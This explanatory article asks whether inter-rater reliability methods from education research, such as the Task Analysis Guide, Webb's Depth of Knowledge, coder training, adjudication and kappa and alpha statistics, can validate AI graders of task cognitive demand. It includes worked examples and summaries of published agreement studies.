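# Can the reliability standards used for human coders in education research validate AI graders of task difficulty and reasoning quality?

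## What does a grader of cognitive demand have to judge?

Cognitive demand is the kind of thinking that a task requires of the person solving it. A student may answer one exercise from memory but have to invent an approach to another on the same topic. Education researchers sort tasks by cognitive demand to find out what a textbook, test or lesson gives students the chance to learn. In *Using the Task Analysis Guide as a Lens to examine Curriculum Reform*, for example, O'Sullivan, O'Shea and Breen sorted 7,635 exercises from Irish school textbooks and found that 89 percent needed only a practised procedure.

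Sorting tasks this way takes judgement, so researchers write down definitions, train people to apply them, and check how often two people working separately put the same task in the same category. Language models now do some of this sorting, as well as related work such as grading written reasoning against a rubric, and researchers often use the same measures of agreement to validate the models.

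### Four levels of demand

The Task Analysis Guide (TAG) is a widely used scheme for mathematics. It grew out of QUASAR, a 1990s US project to improve mathematics teaching in middle schools in poor communities. In *Building Student Capacity for Mathematical Thinking and Reasoning*, Stein, Grover and Henningsen (1996) classified the thinking involved in 144 tasks from the project's lessons. Mary Kay Stein and Margaret Smith then reworked the categories into a guide for teachers, published in 1998, which also drew on earlier research by Walter Doyle on classroom tasks and by Lauren Resnick on high-level thinking. According to Boston's *That's what happened to the Tape-Roll Toss task*, Victoria Bill, who worked with schools, kept sending drafts back until the guide fit on one page of bullet points. That length is handy for teachers, but it leaves graders with four to six short statements per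 level and a good deal to interpret.

*Baseline Performance of AI Tools in Classifying Cognitive Demand of Mathematical Tasks* (Fox, Robles and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven AI tools on twelve tasks that teacher trainers regularly use. Trained experts had already sorted the tasks by cognitive demand, three to a level. The tasks fall into three families. Within each family, the mathematics stays roughly the same while the thinking required changes, so comparing the tasks side by side shows how the levels differ.

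| TAG level | Fractions | Defective light bulbs | T-shirt prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | Give the decimal and percent equivalents of 1/2 and 1/4 | True or false: 4/100 < 4/96 | Name the slope and y-intercept of y = 8x + 15 and two similar equations |
| Procedures without connections | Convert 3/8 to a decimal and a percent | Use cross products to solve 4/96 = x/6000 | Evaluate y = 8x + 15 for three values of x and explain the procedure |
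| Procedures with connections | Find the decimal and percent equivalents of 3/8 on a 10 by 10 grid | Set up and solve a proportion for the defective bulbs in a batch of 6,000, then check the batch against a 4% limit | Find a pricing equation from a table of prices for one to five shirts, and explain it |
| Doing mathematics | Shade 6 squares of a rectangle and explain how to find the percent, decimal and fraction shaded | Same story with no method named: find the number of defects, decide whether the batch passes, and justify the decision | Find a pricing equation from a $15 set-up fee and a charge of $8 per shirt, and explain it |

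In the fractions column, converting 1/2 is a memorization task because most students past the early grades already know that it equals 0.5, or 50 percent. In a memorization task, the student reproduces a fact, rule or definition, and nothing in the task involves why it holds. Few students have memorized the equivalents of 3/8. They divide 3 by 8 to get 0.375, then shift the decimal point to get 37.5 percent. This kind of task is called "procedures without connections" because students can do all of this correctly with no idea what either number means.

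The grid task has the same answer, reached by a different route. A 10 by 10 grid has 100 small squares, so one eighth of it is twelve and a half squares and three eighths is thirty-seven and a half. A student who shades that much can see why the decimal and the percent are two names for one area. There is still a procedure here, and the grid points toward it, but the student has to think about what the squares stand for in order to follow it. (Fox and colleagues print the fraction as 3/8 in the body of their paper and as 3/5 in the appendix. Wayne RESA's *Task Analysis Guide*, a handout adapted from the TAG authors' own casebook, also has 3/5, which comes to a tidier 60 squares. The level is the same either way.)

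The fourth task, in Wayne RESA's version, replaces the hundred squares with a 4-by-10 rectangle. A student might notice that each of the ten columns is a tenth of the area and that the six shaded squares fill one and a half columns, so 15 percent is shaded. Another might start from 6/40 and reduce it to 3/20. The task doesn't prescribe a method, and students have to explain the one they used. Stein and Smith reserve the label "doing mathematics" for tasks like this one, which have no well-rehearsed path and require students to examine the problem's constraints and keep track of their own thinking. Their description also allows that students may feel some anxiety.

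Stein and colleagues counted procedures with connections and doing mathematics as high-level demand, and the other two levels as low. Because procedures can fall on either side of this line, a grader cannot tell high from low by checking whether a task involves a procedure. This distinction also matters most in practice. The QUASAR research, as Fox and colleagues summarize it, showed that low-level tasks almost never lead to high-level thinking in class, so a teacher who mistakes a low-level task for a high-level one will probably not get that thinking from the lesson. Mistaking the grid task for the rectangle task matters much less.

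### The student behind the task

A task's wording provides some of the evidence for its level. In the light-bulb family, the third-level task differs from the fourth-level one mainly because it tells students to set up a proportion, which gives away the method. Other phrases that look just as informative are very weak evidence. One task asks students to evaluate y = 8x + 15 and "explain the procedure", but the experts put it at the second level. That rating is consistent with the TAG, which allows low-level tasks to include explanations that only describe the steps.

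The rest of the evidence lies outside the text. *Finding High-Quality Math Tasks Online* (Edutopia, 2019) gives the example of a worksheet of one-digit additions. The same worksheet is a memorization task for a fourth grader, who should know the sums by heart, but a kindergartner who is just learning to put two parts together has to carry out a procedure.

O'Sullivan and colleagues faced the same problem with older students, and handled it by reading each exercise against the pages before it. If the book had just worked through very similar examples, students could copy the method, so they coded the exercise as a procedure without connections. If students had to choose among procedures and think about the choice, they coded it one level higher. One exercise gives the opening terms of the Fibonacci sequence (0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8), in which each term is the sum of the two before it, and students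 must describe the rule and continue the sequence. O'Sullivan and colleagues coded it as doing mathematics because the book had not yet shown students any sequence in which a term depends on more than one earlier term. If the book had included a worked example of such a sequence one page earlier, their rule would have put the same exercise at a lower level.

*Active Learning in Mathematics, Part II* (Braun, Bremser and colleagues, 2015) points out that in university mathematics, too, a proof has no level of cognitive demand in itself. Students might memorize it, build a concrete example that follows its method, or compare it with another proof of the same result, and each is a different task. Braun and colleagues add that the demand can also depend on a student's stage of intellectual development, since people who expect every question to have a known answer find their first real proofs much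 harder.

So a grader has to assume a student, usually one with the knowledge that is normal for the grade or one who has read the book up to this page. Fox and colleagues gave their tools the TAG and the text of one task, but no information about a class or a preceding lesson. A student who has only just met decimals would work out 1/2 by division, so "procedures without connections" would be a defensible rating for the first task in the table.

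Graders also need to know how much text makes up one task. Stein and colleagues treated a stretch of classroom work on one mathematical idea as a single task, averaging 24 minutes, and told coders to pick the level that fitted most of it. O'Sullivan and colleagues counted each part of a multi-part exercise separately. A long problem with three routine parts and one demanding part would count as one low-level task under the first rule, and as three low-level tasks and one high-level task under the second.

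Someone who grades a task from its text can judge what the task calls for, but finding out what students do with it takes observation. Stein and colleagues distinguished the task as it appears in the materials, as the teacher sets it up, and as students carry it out. They found that high-level tasks tended to lose cognitive demand between the teacher's setup and the students' work.

### Webb's Depth of Knowledge

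The other common four-level scheme is Depth of Knowledge (DOK), which the education researcher Norman Webb developed in the late 1990s. It covers all school subjects and was originally meant for checking whether a state's tests are as demanding as the standards they are supposed to measure. Webb describes the levels in *Webb Alignment Criteria* as recall, skill or concept, strategic thinking and extended thinking. Level 1 includes simple algorithms as well as facts, so converting 3/8 to a decimal would probably be at the same level as giving the equivalents of 1/2, whereas the TAG puts them on separate levels. Level 2 requires some decision about how to approach the problem, and level 3 requires reasoning, planning and the use of evidence. Level 4 requires complex reasoning, most likely over an extended period, but a long task is not level 4 for that reason alone. Measuring a river's temperature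 every day for a month and graphing the result is still level 2. Because the two schemes draw their boundaries in different places, their level numbers are not equivalent.

DOK graders face the same two problems as TAG graders. In *An Inside Look at Webb's Depth of Knowledge*, Webb (2023) warns against a popular chart that assigns verbs to levels, because the same verb can fit tasks at different levels. Students can "identify" a circle among some shapes, or identify a strategy for improving school attendance from several sources of data. Central Rivers AEA, a regional education agency, also tells graders to allow for the prior knowledge typical of the grade level.

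### Demand and difficulty

Item difficulty is how often a given population fails a task, and it is measured by counting responses. *Module 3e Difficulty and Cognitive Complexity* (Brophy, 2018) has test writers predict whether an item will be easy (more than 70 percent correct) or hard (less than 40 percent), then replaces the prediction with the percentage who answered correctly.

A task can be very hard and require almost no thinking. Webb's example is the 37th digit of pi. Nearly everyone will fail to produce it, and those who succeed will have remembered it. The Fibonacci exercise may well be easy but require real thought. O'Sullivan and colleagues studied textbooks, not students' answers, so they have no success rate for it, but it is easy to imagine a class in which most students spot the rule within a few minutes. The task would still count as doing mathematics, because the students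 would have found the rule for themselves.

Cognitive demand and difficulty are easy to confuse because both depend on what students have had the chance to learn. Demand changes when new knowledge changes how students reach the answer, as when a child starts remembering it instead of counting. Difficulty changes whenever more or fewer students answer correctly, even if the cause is a flaw in the item. Webb's alignment method has a separate check for items that students may miss because of cultural bias or specialized knowledge unrelated to the skill being tested. A grader who reads only the task can argue for its level of demand but can only predict its difficulty.

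### The vocabulary of measurement

A codebook is the set of written definitions, decision rules and examples that graders follow, and a coder is a person who uses it to assign categories. The one-page TAG is less than a full codebook, and people add different conditions to it. Wayne RESA's handout adds that a doing-mathematics task requires students to justify their solution, and Edutopia's guide adds that such a task must be solvable in more than one way. Neither condition is among Stein and Smith's six bullet points for that level, so two teams that both report using the TAG may be applying different rules.

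A model judge is a language model with a fixed version and prompt that uses a rubric to assign categories or scores. If the version or the prompt changes, it counts as a different judge.

An expert label is the category that trained experts settled on for an item, which researchers use as the standard of comparison. It is still a judgement, and some labels are debatable. For example, the experts in Fox and colleagues' study labelled "4/100 < 4/96" as memorization, while granting that students can solve it by a routine algorithm and that few people have memorized it.

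Reliability here is the degree to which independent coders give the same items the same codes. Accuracy is the share of items on which a coder's code matches the expert label. Suppose two coders sort the twelve tasks in the table, and both put all three doing-mathematics tasks one level too low but code the other nine correctly. They agree on all twelve tasks, but each has an accuracy of 75 percent.

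Their mistake is a systematic error, one that repeats in the same direction on the same kind of item, so that more data does not average it out. Random error is independent from one item or occasion to the next, as when a tired coder slips on a task and would get it right tomorrow. A second opinion from someone whose slips are independent will often catch a random error. It does nothing about a systematic one that both people share. (The AI tools that Fox and colleagues tested leaned toward the two middle levels.)

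Validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of what it is meant to measure. Twelve correct answers out of twelve would not establish that a grader's scores are valid. The procedures-without-connections tasks in this set average 17 words, and two of the doing-mathematics tasks average 63, so a grader could tell those groups apart by length without considering what a student has to think about.

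A human coder qualifies for this work by learning the codebook, agreeing with a second coder on a sample of tasks, and discussing any disagreements. Human coders also bring background that nobody needs to test. For example, most have been students and can imagine being stuck. A model judge can reach the same agreement figure without any of that background, so the question is whether the evidence that qualifies a human coder also qualifies the model.

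## How do education researchers get human coders to agree?

Researchers usually start with a codebook and train the coders on examples. Two people then code some of the same items separately, and the researchers calculate how often their codes matched. Next, the coders resolve their disagreements, and the researchers revise the codebook where it caused problems. Someone also checks periodically that the coders are still applying the codebook as they did at the start.

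The 1996 study behind the TAG followed most of these steps, but its data were much messier than a page of exercises. Stein and colleagues drew their 144 tasks from a pool of 620, balanced across four schools, three school years and three seasons. The coders usually read 10 to 15 pages of a trained observer's notes on each lesson instead of watching it. For 11 tasks, the notes had too little detail to support a decision, so the coders went back to the videotape or the classroom materials.

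### Writing the codebook

Stein and colleagues drafted their categories from earlier research and the reform documents of the time, then revised them by trying to code real lesson notes. In the final system, coders made 19 decisions per task. Some were nearly clerical, such as how many minutes the task took and whether the teacher had set it up as group work. Others took a lot of inference, such as what kind of thinking the task required as the teacher set it up, what kind most of the students actually did, and why a demanding task had become less demanding.

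Definitions alone rarely settle such questions, so a codebook also needs decision rules for awkward cases. One rule is to code a mixed task by whatever fits most of it. Another, used by O'Sullivan and colleagues, is to check the preceding pages of the textbook. Without a rule, two careful people using the same definitions could easily choose different codes without either making a mistake.

For most questions, Stein and colleagues' coders could also choose "other" and write a phrase. Working separately, the coders repeatedly found lessons where the teacher set up a doing-mathematics task and the students worked on it in a way that none of the codes described. They agreed to record these with one fixed phrase, *inadequate implementation of "doing mathematics"*, so that the researchers could find them later. Without the "other" option, the coders would have had to put these lessons in the nearest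 existing category, and their agreement would have looked excellent if they had all picked the same one.

There is little evidence that adding finer levels to an ambiguous scheme helps coders agree. In *On the reliability of applying educational taxonomies*, Coleman (2017) reviewed 21 studies in which people sorted educational material by the thinking involved. One team had reported that splitting the levels of its scheme raised agreement, but Coleman points out that in the team's own figures, the correlation between coders was lower for the split version (0.60) than for the original (0.66).

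### Training the coders

Training normally relies on anchor examples, which are items whose level experts have already settled. Trainees code them, compare their answers with the experts' and discuss the differences. Some projects end the training with an exam. In *When Rater Reliability Is Not Enough*, Hill, Charalambous and Kraft (2012) trained ten graduate students and former teachers for two days to score features of videotaped mathematics lessons as low, medium or high. The exam had 16 short segments from four lessons, chosen to cover a wide range of quality. The researchers excluded anyone whose scores differed from the master scores by more than 0.20 points on average, and one person failed. They remark that a school system that requires its principals to do the rating cannot exclude those who fail.

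If all the trainees share a misreading, an exam of this kind can reveal it where comparing them with each other would not, as long as the experts who set the master scores do not share it.

The Instructional Quality Assessment (IQA) gives some idea of how well newcomers can learn to score with training. Researchers based mainly at the University of Pittsburgh developed it in the early 2000s to rate lessons and assignments on four-point rubrics. Its rubric for the "potential of the task" follows Stein and colleagues' categories closely. A score of 1 means memorization or no mathematics, 2 means procedures without connections, and 3 and 4 both mean high-level tasks, with 4 reserved for those that call for explicit connections or reasoning.

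The first pilot of the Instructional Quality Assessment, in 2003, tested whether people who had not helped write the rubrics could learn to use them. The team trained graduate students for two and a half days. Boston and Wolf (2004) reported the mathematics results in *Using the Instructional Quality Assessment (IQA) Toolkit to Assess Academic Rigor*. The two raters gave the same score to 5 of 15 lessons on the rubric for the potential of the task. Across all the mathematics rubrics, their scores matched 47.6 percent of the time and were within one point of each other 95.2 percent of the time.

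A one-point disagreement matters more at some points on this scale than at others. In *Assessing academic rigor in mathematics instruction*, Boston and Wolf (2006) rated the exact agreement as poor to fair. Agreement rose to 64.6 percent when they merged levels 3 and 4 across the mathematics rubrics, and almost as much, to 63.0 percent, when they merged levels 2 and 3 instead. So the raters often disagreed about whether something was low-level or high-level, which is the distinction a teacher most needs.

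The same raters agreed more often when they moved on to 54 written assignments, giving matching scores for potential of the task on 65.5 percent of them. Boston and Wolf attribute this to experience. Experience probably helped, but a rater can also reread an assignment, and each one came with a cover sheet on which the teacher described the task and the grading criteria.

Matsumura, Slater and colleagues (2006, *Measuring Reading Comprehension and Mathematics Instruction in Urban Middle Schools*) improved the training for their second pilot, in the 2004–05 school year, and used more experienced raters, most of them members of the research team.

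| | First pilot | Second pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Who rated the lessons | Graduate students new to the rubrics | Research team members and one graduate student |
| Exact agreement, mathematics lessons | 47.6% (15 lessons) | 81.8% (7 lessons) |
| Exact agreement, mathematics assignments | 63.5% (54 assignments) | 76.3% (35 assignments) |
| Exact agreement on potential of the task, lessons | 33.3% | 71.4% |

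The improvement is large, but the samples are very small. The 71.4 percent agreement on potential of the task means the coders agreed on five of seven lessons, and one more mismatch would have lowered it to 57 percent. The overall 81.8 percent is an average over eleven rubrics, most of which concern the class discussion or the teacher's expectations rather than the task. Agreement on one rubric, the clarity of the teacher's expectations, was only 42.9 percent.

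We can't tell from these two pilots how much of the gain came from the training, because the raters also changed, and the schools went from elementary to middle. I expect the change of raters explains a good part of the gain, because people who helped build a rubric know what its authors meant, including what they didn't write down.

The 81.8 percent also comes from practice classrooms outside the study, where pairs of raters tested themselves beforehand. In the study itself, only one rater observed each teacher.

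More practice does not always resolve disagreements between coders. *Evaluating mathematics lessons for cognitive demand (2023)* describes a training program that ran into trouble, based on the coding sheets of ten people learning to rate recorded lessons. Some of the trainees' differences with the experts concerned the social side of the lesson, such as the teacher's explanations or the students' struggle and discussion, and the trainers could spot these by reading the sheets. To find differences over the mathematics itself, the researchers had to watch the lessons again.

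The novices wrote about mathematical objects even when the teacher had mainly explained calculations with them. The experts looked for objects that invited students to explore, and often noted that there were none. For example, if a teacher showed how to turn fractions into decimals, a novice could write that the class worked on how fractions relate to decimals, which is true and sounds demanding. Only the recording would show that the students just had to follow the steps. The study traces the gap to the coders' different ideas of good teaching, which they brought with them and read into the manual. Going through the manual again will not necessarily change those ideas.

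Professionals have similar trouble with Depth of Knowledge. Wyse and Viger (2011), in *How Item Writers Understand Depth of Knowledge*, found that many people who wrote questions for one state's alternate tests understood the key features of Depth of Knowledge, but some struggled to say what it meant and had misconceptions about it. The writers' ratings were also not fully consistent with those of committees of educators.

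### Double coding a sample

Stein and colleagues assigned their tasks to four coders at random, while making sure each coder got a similar share of the tasks from every school and every year. Otherwise, a coder who tended to see high-level thinking everywhere could have made one school look better than the rest. Two coders independently coded the same notes for 36 of the 144 tasks, three from each school in each year.

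Their agreement ranged from 53 to 100 percent and averaged 79 percent. Stein and colleagues considered this high enough, given how much reading and inference the work took. But the average covers all the coding decisions, including nearly clerical ones, so agreement on cognitive demand alone could have been well below 79 percent. The average also includes matches that would have occurred by chance. Hill and colleagues warn that even 80 percent agreement can hide problems, partly because of such chance matches.

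The other 108 tasks had only one coder each. If the double-coded sample was typical, about a fifth of the decisions on those tasks would also have been different with another coder. Double coding a quarter of the items lets researchers estimate disagreement across the whole set, but they can find and resolve specific disagreements only in that quarter.

### Panels of reviewers

Norman Webb's method for comparing a state's test with its standards uses a panel of coders instead of a pair. *Alignment Analysis of Nebraska Content Standards and Indicators (2010)* describes one such panel. Seven reviewers, four from Nebraska and three from other states, first learned the Depth of Knowledge levels from definitions and sample questions. They rated each of the state's detailed learning goals separately, then discussed their ratings until they reached a consensus. Next they took the tests. They coded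 the first three questions of a test individually and then discussed them, but did not have to agree. They coded the rest alone.

Across seven grade-level tests, a correlation-based measure of reliability ranged from 0.75 to 0.86, above the report's 0.70 threshold for acceptable reliability. Yet all seven reviewers gave the same level to only 12 to 38 percent of the questions, depending on the grade.

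These results are compatible because unanimity is hard for seven people to reach. If each reviewer independently picked the most popular level 85 percent of the time, all seven would pick it on only about 32 percent of questions. At 74 percent each, they would be unanimous on about 12 percent. The correlation, by contrast, tends to rise as a panel adds reviewers. Ratings from a panel like this are probably reliable enough to judge a whole test, where the method averages them, but they are much less reliable for the level of any single question.

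The results can also depend on who the raters are. In *Measurement Issues in the Alignment of Standards and Assessments* (Herman, Webb and Zuniga, 2007), 20 university faculty members and high school teachers compared the mathematics questions on California's Golden State Examination with a list of what entering university students should know. They chose a topic for each question, judged how central it was, and assigned a depth of knowledge. Their judgements varied considerably, and different subsets of the 20 produced different results for how well the exam fit the list. An earlier report on the exam, *Alignment and college admissions* (Herman, Webb and Zuniga, 2003), found moderate to strong agreement between faculty and teachers on topics, and a good fit overall.

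In *Alignment of mathematics state-level standards and assessments*, Webb, Herman and Webb (2006) reanalyzed a state-level comparison of a test with standards, this time accounting for disagreement among reviewers. The test appeared to match the standards less closely than before, and the set of standards it appeared to cover well also changed.

### How much agreement varies

Most of the studies in Coleman's review used Bloom's taxonomy, a 1956 scheme that orders thinking from knowledge up to evaluation, or some adaptation of it. The majority reported at least moderate reliability. Reliability varied widely, though, even among studies that corrected for chance. The table gives a selection of results, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The last figure is a Krippendorff's alpha and the others are kappas.

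| What people coded | Scheme | Coders | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 282 messages from group discussions in mathematics | Bloom | 2 | 0.95 |
| 80 physics textbook questions | Physics version of Marzano and Kendall's taxonomy | 2 panels of 3 | 0.70 to 0.85 between pairs |
| 585 biology exam questions | Bloom | 3 | 0.53 |
| 102 Swedish chemistry standards | Revised Bloom | 2 | 0.45 |
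| The same 102 standards | Porter's taxonomy | The same 2 | 0.07 |
| 35 Swedish mathematics objectives | Revised Bloom | 4 assessment experts | 0.47, later 0.41 |
| The same 35 objectives | Revised Bloom | 4 teachers | 0.15, later 0.24 |
| 6 exam questions | Bloom | 21 pharmacy faculty | 0.25 |

Comparing across the whole table is risky because almost everything differs from one study to the next. The two Swedish pairs are more informative. In one, the same coders applied two schemes to the same chemistry standards, and agreement fell from moderate with the first scheme to almost nothing with the second. In the other, experts and teachers applied the same scheme to the same mathematics objectives, and the experts agreed with each other far more than the teachers did.

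The mathematics figures come from a 2009 study by G. Näsström, who had both panels discuss the taxonomy and look at examples before they began. Some months later, Näsström asked everyone to code the objectives again. On average, the experts repeated their earlier code 51 percent of the time and the teachers 25 percent. Most of the teachers had no stable reading of the categories, so their low agreement did not come mainly from settled differences of opinion. A good deal of their error was probably random.

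The pharmacy result is odd for another reason: the six questions came from a teaching website that gave each one as an example of a specific level. The twenty-one lecturers could not agree on the questions' levels, though six questions are too few to conclude much.

Many researchers recommend training to improve low agreement, but none of the 21 studies tested its effect with an experiment. Several did not explain how they calculated their figures. Coleman adds that studies with poor reliability are less likely to be published, so the typical project may have lower reliability than the published ones.

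### Settling disagreements

In the 1996 study, pairs of coders held consensus sessions over five weeks. Each coder worked alone on two to ten tasks, then met with a colleague to resolve every disagreement on the tasks they shared. This adjudication gives each item the single label that the later analysis needs. It also helps improve the codebook, because coders who explain to each other why they chose different levels often find that a definition has two readings. The researchers can then add a rule or an example.

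A final label that raters settle on together doesn't show whether they first disagreed. Boston and Wolf's raters scored lessons separately and then agreed on final scores, which the study used to compare two school districts. The average potential of the lesson tasks was 2.75 in one district and 2.50 in the other. Those averages don't show that the raters had initially agreed on a third of the lessons. Boston and Wolf also published the original agreement, but readers can't recover it from a study that releases only the final labels.

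Adjudication can inflate reliability figures. In one study that Coleman reviewed, two raters classified 83 medical exam questions, then discussed them and agreed on final levels. The reported kappas, 0.7 and 0.8, compare each rater with those final levels. Because both raters helped set those levels, the kappas are a poor measure of how much the raters agreed before the discussion.

Coders may also reach consensus because one defers to another. In the first IQA pilot, a member of the project staff joined each classroom visit and the discussion that set the final rating. A graduate student newly trained by the project could easily defer to that person. The final score would be the same whether the student was persuaded or outranked. Keeping the first codes and noting who changed their mind takes little work, and it lets others see how often the senior person's rating prevailed.

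Anyone who later uses the labels as an answer key can't distinguish a task that every expert placed at the third level from one they argued over for twenty minutes, because both are recorded as a 3. A new coder or model that assigns the level the losing side argued for gets the same mark as a coder who misunderstood the task completely.

### Watching for drift

Drift is a change over time in how a coder applies the same codebook. Stein and colleagues credited their frequent sessions with limiting drift, since no coder worked alone long enough to depart far from the shared meaning of the codes. Such sessions help less when coders drift together. If a pair begins in the third week to count any request for an explanation as a sign of high-level demand, their agreement figure will stay high even though tasks from the first and fifth weeks are coded under different rules.

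Agreement that improves during scoring can create a similar problem. In the first IQA pilot, the raters agreed more often as the work went on, which Boston and Wolf found encouraging. But it also means that the raters were still learning when they scored the first lessons.

To detect a change that both coders share, researchers need to compare their codes with a fixed reference, not just with each other. They can have the coders recode some items from the first week without seeing the old codes, much as Näsström did with the whole set, to check whether their coding has changed since they started. They can also mix in items with master scores, like those in Hill and colleagues' exam, to look for both such changes and misreadings the coders have shared since the first day.

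## What do the agreement statistics measure?

The simplest way to summarize double coding is exact agreement, the share of tasks to which two coders gave the same code:

$$A_o = \frac{\text{tasks given the same code}}{\text{tasks coded by both}}$$

The 79 percent in the 1996 study is an average of figures like this. Exact agreement is easy to understand but hard to compare between studies, because some matches would occur even if nobody read the tasks. Artstein and Poesio explain in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that these chance matches are more common when there are fewer categories or when most items belong to one category. For example, coders who pick at random agree half the time with two categories but only a quarter of the time with four.

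### Agreement beyond chance

Jacob Cohen's kappa, published in 1960, subtracts the agreement expected by chance ($A_e$) and divides by the most that coders could have achieved beyond it:

$$\kappa = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}, \qquad A_e = \sum_k p_k q_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of tasks that one coder put at level $k$, and $q_k$ is the other coder's share. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the chance level, and negative for agreement below that level.

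Suppose two coders agree on 79 percent of tasks, and each puts a quarter of the tasks at each TAG level. The chance that both pick a given level is 0.25 × 0.25, or 0.0625. Over the four levels, this adds up to a chance agreement of 0.25, so kappa is (0.79 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or 0.72.

Now suppose the two coders rate a textbook of routine exercises, and both assign the four levels to 5, 80, 10 and 5 percent of the tasks. Chance agreement is 0.05² + 0.80² + 0.10² + 0.05² = 0.655. They still agree on 79 percent of tasks, but kappa is only (0.79 − 0.655) / (1 − 0.655) = 0.39.

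### When one level dominates

This drop is called the prevalence effect, and researchers disagree about whether it is a flaw. *The Kappa Statistic* (Di Eugenio and Glass, 2004) gives an extreme example. Two coders label 100 uses of the word "okay" as either accepting a proposal or just acknowledging it, and they agree on 90. Kappa is 0.80 if both labels are equally common, but −0.048 if each coder uses "accept" 95 times.

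Di Eugenio and Glass want to conclude that the coders agree substantially in both cases. They recommend also reporting $2A_o - 1$, which is 0.80 both times. The kappa formula gives this value for two categories if chance agreement is fixed at one half. The equivalent for four levels fixes chance agreement at one quarter, which would give 0.72 for the textbook as well.

Artstein and Poesio defend the low value. They argue that reliability means being able to tell categories apart, and that coders can agree often without doing so when one category dominates. In the skewed "okay" example, each coder found five acknowledgements, but they had none in common. They also show that when one of two categories is rare, kappa is roughly the share of items one coder put in the rare category that the other coder also put there.

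Their argument seems stronger for cognitive demand. A coder who labelled every exercise in the textbook "procedures without connections" without reading any of them would agree with a colleague on 80 percent of them, one percentage point more than the two careful coders did, but would have a kappa of zero. This skew is realistic, since the Irish textbooks that O'Sullivan and colleagues coded were even more skewed.

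Most of the codes can be right even when kappa is low. Artstein and Poesio point out that if 95 percent of items belong to one category, even random coding in those proportions will get most of them right. Kappa depends on the mix of tasks as well as on the coders. A test set with three tasks at each level, like the one Fox and colleagues used, will usually produce a higher kappa than a real textbook coded with the same care.

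The effect appears in real data from the Instructional Quality Assessment. Wilhelm, Rouse and Jones (2018), in *Exploring Differences in Measurement and Reporting of Classroom Observation Inter-Rater Reliability*, list figures from a 2014 study of 213 middle school teachers. Raters agreed on 62.6 percent of scores for the potential of the task and 77.4 percent for its implementation, a gap of almost 15 points. The kappas were 0.41 and 0.48. Solving the kappa formula for chance agreement gives about 37 percent for potential and 57 percent for implementation, so most of the gap came from implementation scores bunching together.

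### Near misses and ordered levels

Cohen's kappa counts a confusion between levels 1 and 4 the same as one between levels 3 and 4. To see what difference the order of the levels can make, take 200 invented tasks from the skewed textbook, on which the coders never differ by more than one level:

| | Coder B: 1 | Coder B: 2 | Coder B: 3 | Coder B: 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
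| Coder A: 2 | 5 | 143 | 12 | 0 | 160 |
| Coder A: 3 | 0 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 20 |
| Coder A: 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 10 | 160 | 20 | 10 | 200 |

Quadratic weighted kappa penalizes each disagreement by the square of its distance, so a gap of two levels costs four times as much as a gap of one:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{j,k}(j-k)^2\,O_{jk}}{\sum_{j,k}(j-k)^2\,p_j q_k}$$

$O_{jk}$ is the share of tasks that coder A put at level $j$ and coder B at level $k$. The numerator is the average squared distance between the two codes, and the denominator is what that average would be if the coders assigned levels independently, each with their own level frequencies. In the table, the numerator is 0.21 and the denominator is 0.655 (equal to the earlier chance agreement only by coincidence), so weighted kappa is $1 - 0.21/0.655 \approx 0.68$.

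If the levels were equally common and all disagreements were one level apart, weighted kappa would be 0.92. If all of them were two levels apart, it would fall to 0.66. Ordinary kappa would be 0.72 either way.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, gives its general form:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}, \qquad D_o = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j,k} o_{jk}\,\delta_{jk}^2, \qquad D_e = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{j,k} n_j n_k\,\delta_{jk}^2$$

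$D_o$ is the average disagreement between codes given to the same task, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between any two codes in the whole pool, regardless of coder or task. The total number of codes is $n$ (400 in the example), and $n_j$ of them are at level $j$. The count $o_{jk}$ is how often levels $j$ and $k$ occur together on the same task, with each pair counted in both orders. If $m$ coders coded a task, each of its pairs counts as $1/(m-1)$. The formula therefore works for any number of coders, even when some coders skipped some tasks.

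The researcher chooses the distance $\delta$. For unordered categories, it is 1 for any mismatch, which gives an alpha of 0.39 in the example, almost the same as kappa. For ordered levels, Krippendorff measures distance by how many codes lie between two levels. Because so many of the textbook's codes are at level 2, confusing levels 2 and 3 counts 36 times as much as confusing levels 3 and 4. This distance gives an ordinal alpha of 0.59.

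The intraclass correlation is the share of variation in the codes that comes from differences between tasks rather than between coders. It treats the levels as equally spaced numbers. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, note that for two coders, an early version of the statistic equals alpha with squared numerical distances. Later versions differ in whether they count a constant gap between coders as error, so a report needs to name the version. Rank correlations always ignore such a gap, and Wilhelm and colleagues point out that the correlation can be 1 even if one rater always scores one level higher.

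| Statistic | What counts as chance | Use of the order of levels | Equal levels | Skewed textbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | Nothing | None | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Cohen's kappa | Each coder's own frequencies | None | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | Each coder's own frequencies | Equal steps | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Ordinal alpha | All coders' frequencies pooled | Steps based on ranks | 0.92 | 0.59 |
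| Intraclass correlation | No chance model, only a comparison of variances | Equal steps | 0.92 | 0.68 |

(Both columns assume that every disagreement is one level apart.)

Quadratic weighted kappa and ordinal alpha are the most natural choices for four ordered levels, but neither gives extra weight to disagreements that cross the line between low and high demand. A simple remedy is to merge the levels into low and high and recalculate kappa. In the example, the coders agree on low or high for 88 percent of tasks, with a kappa of 0.53. Printing the full table also helps, because it shows that coder B agreed with only 18 of coder A's 30 high-demand codes.

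The choice between separate and pooled frequencies matters when coders use the labels at different rates. In another of Di Eugenio and Glass's examples, two coders agree on 65 of 100 items and use the labels about equally often, and kappa is 0.27. If one coder uses the first label 75 times and the other uses it 40 times, but they still agree on 65 items, kappa rises to 0.42, while a version with pooled frequencies stays at 0.27.

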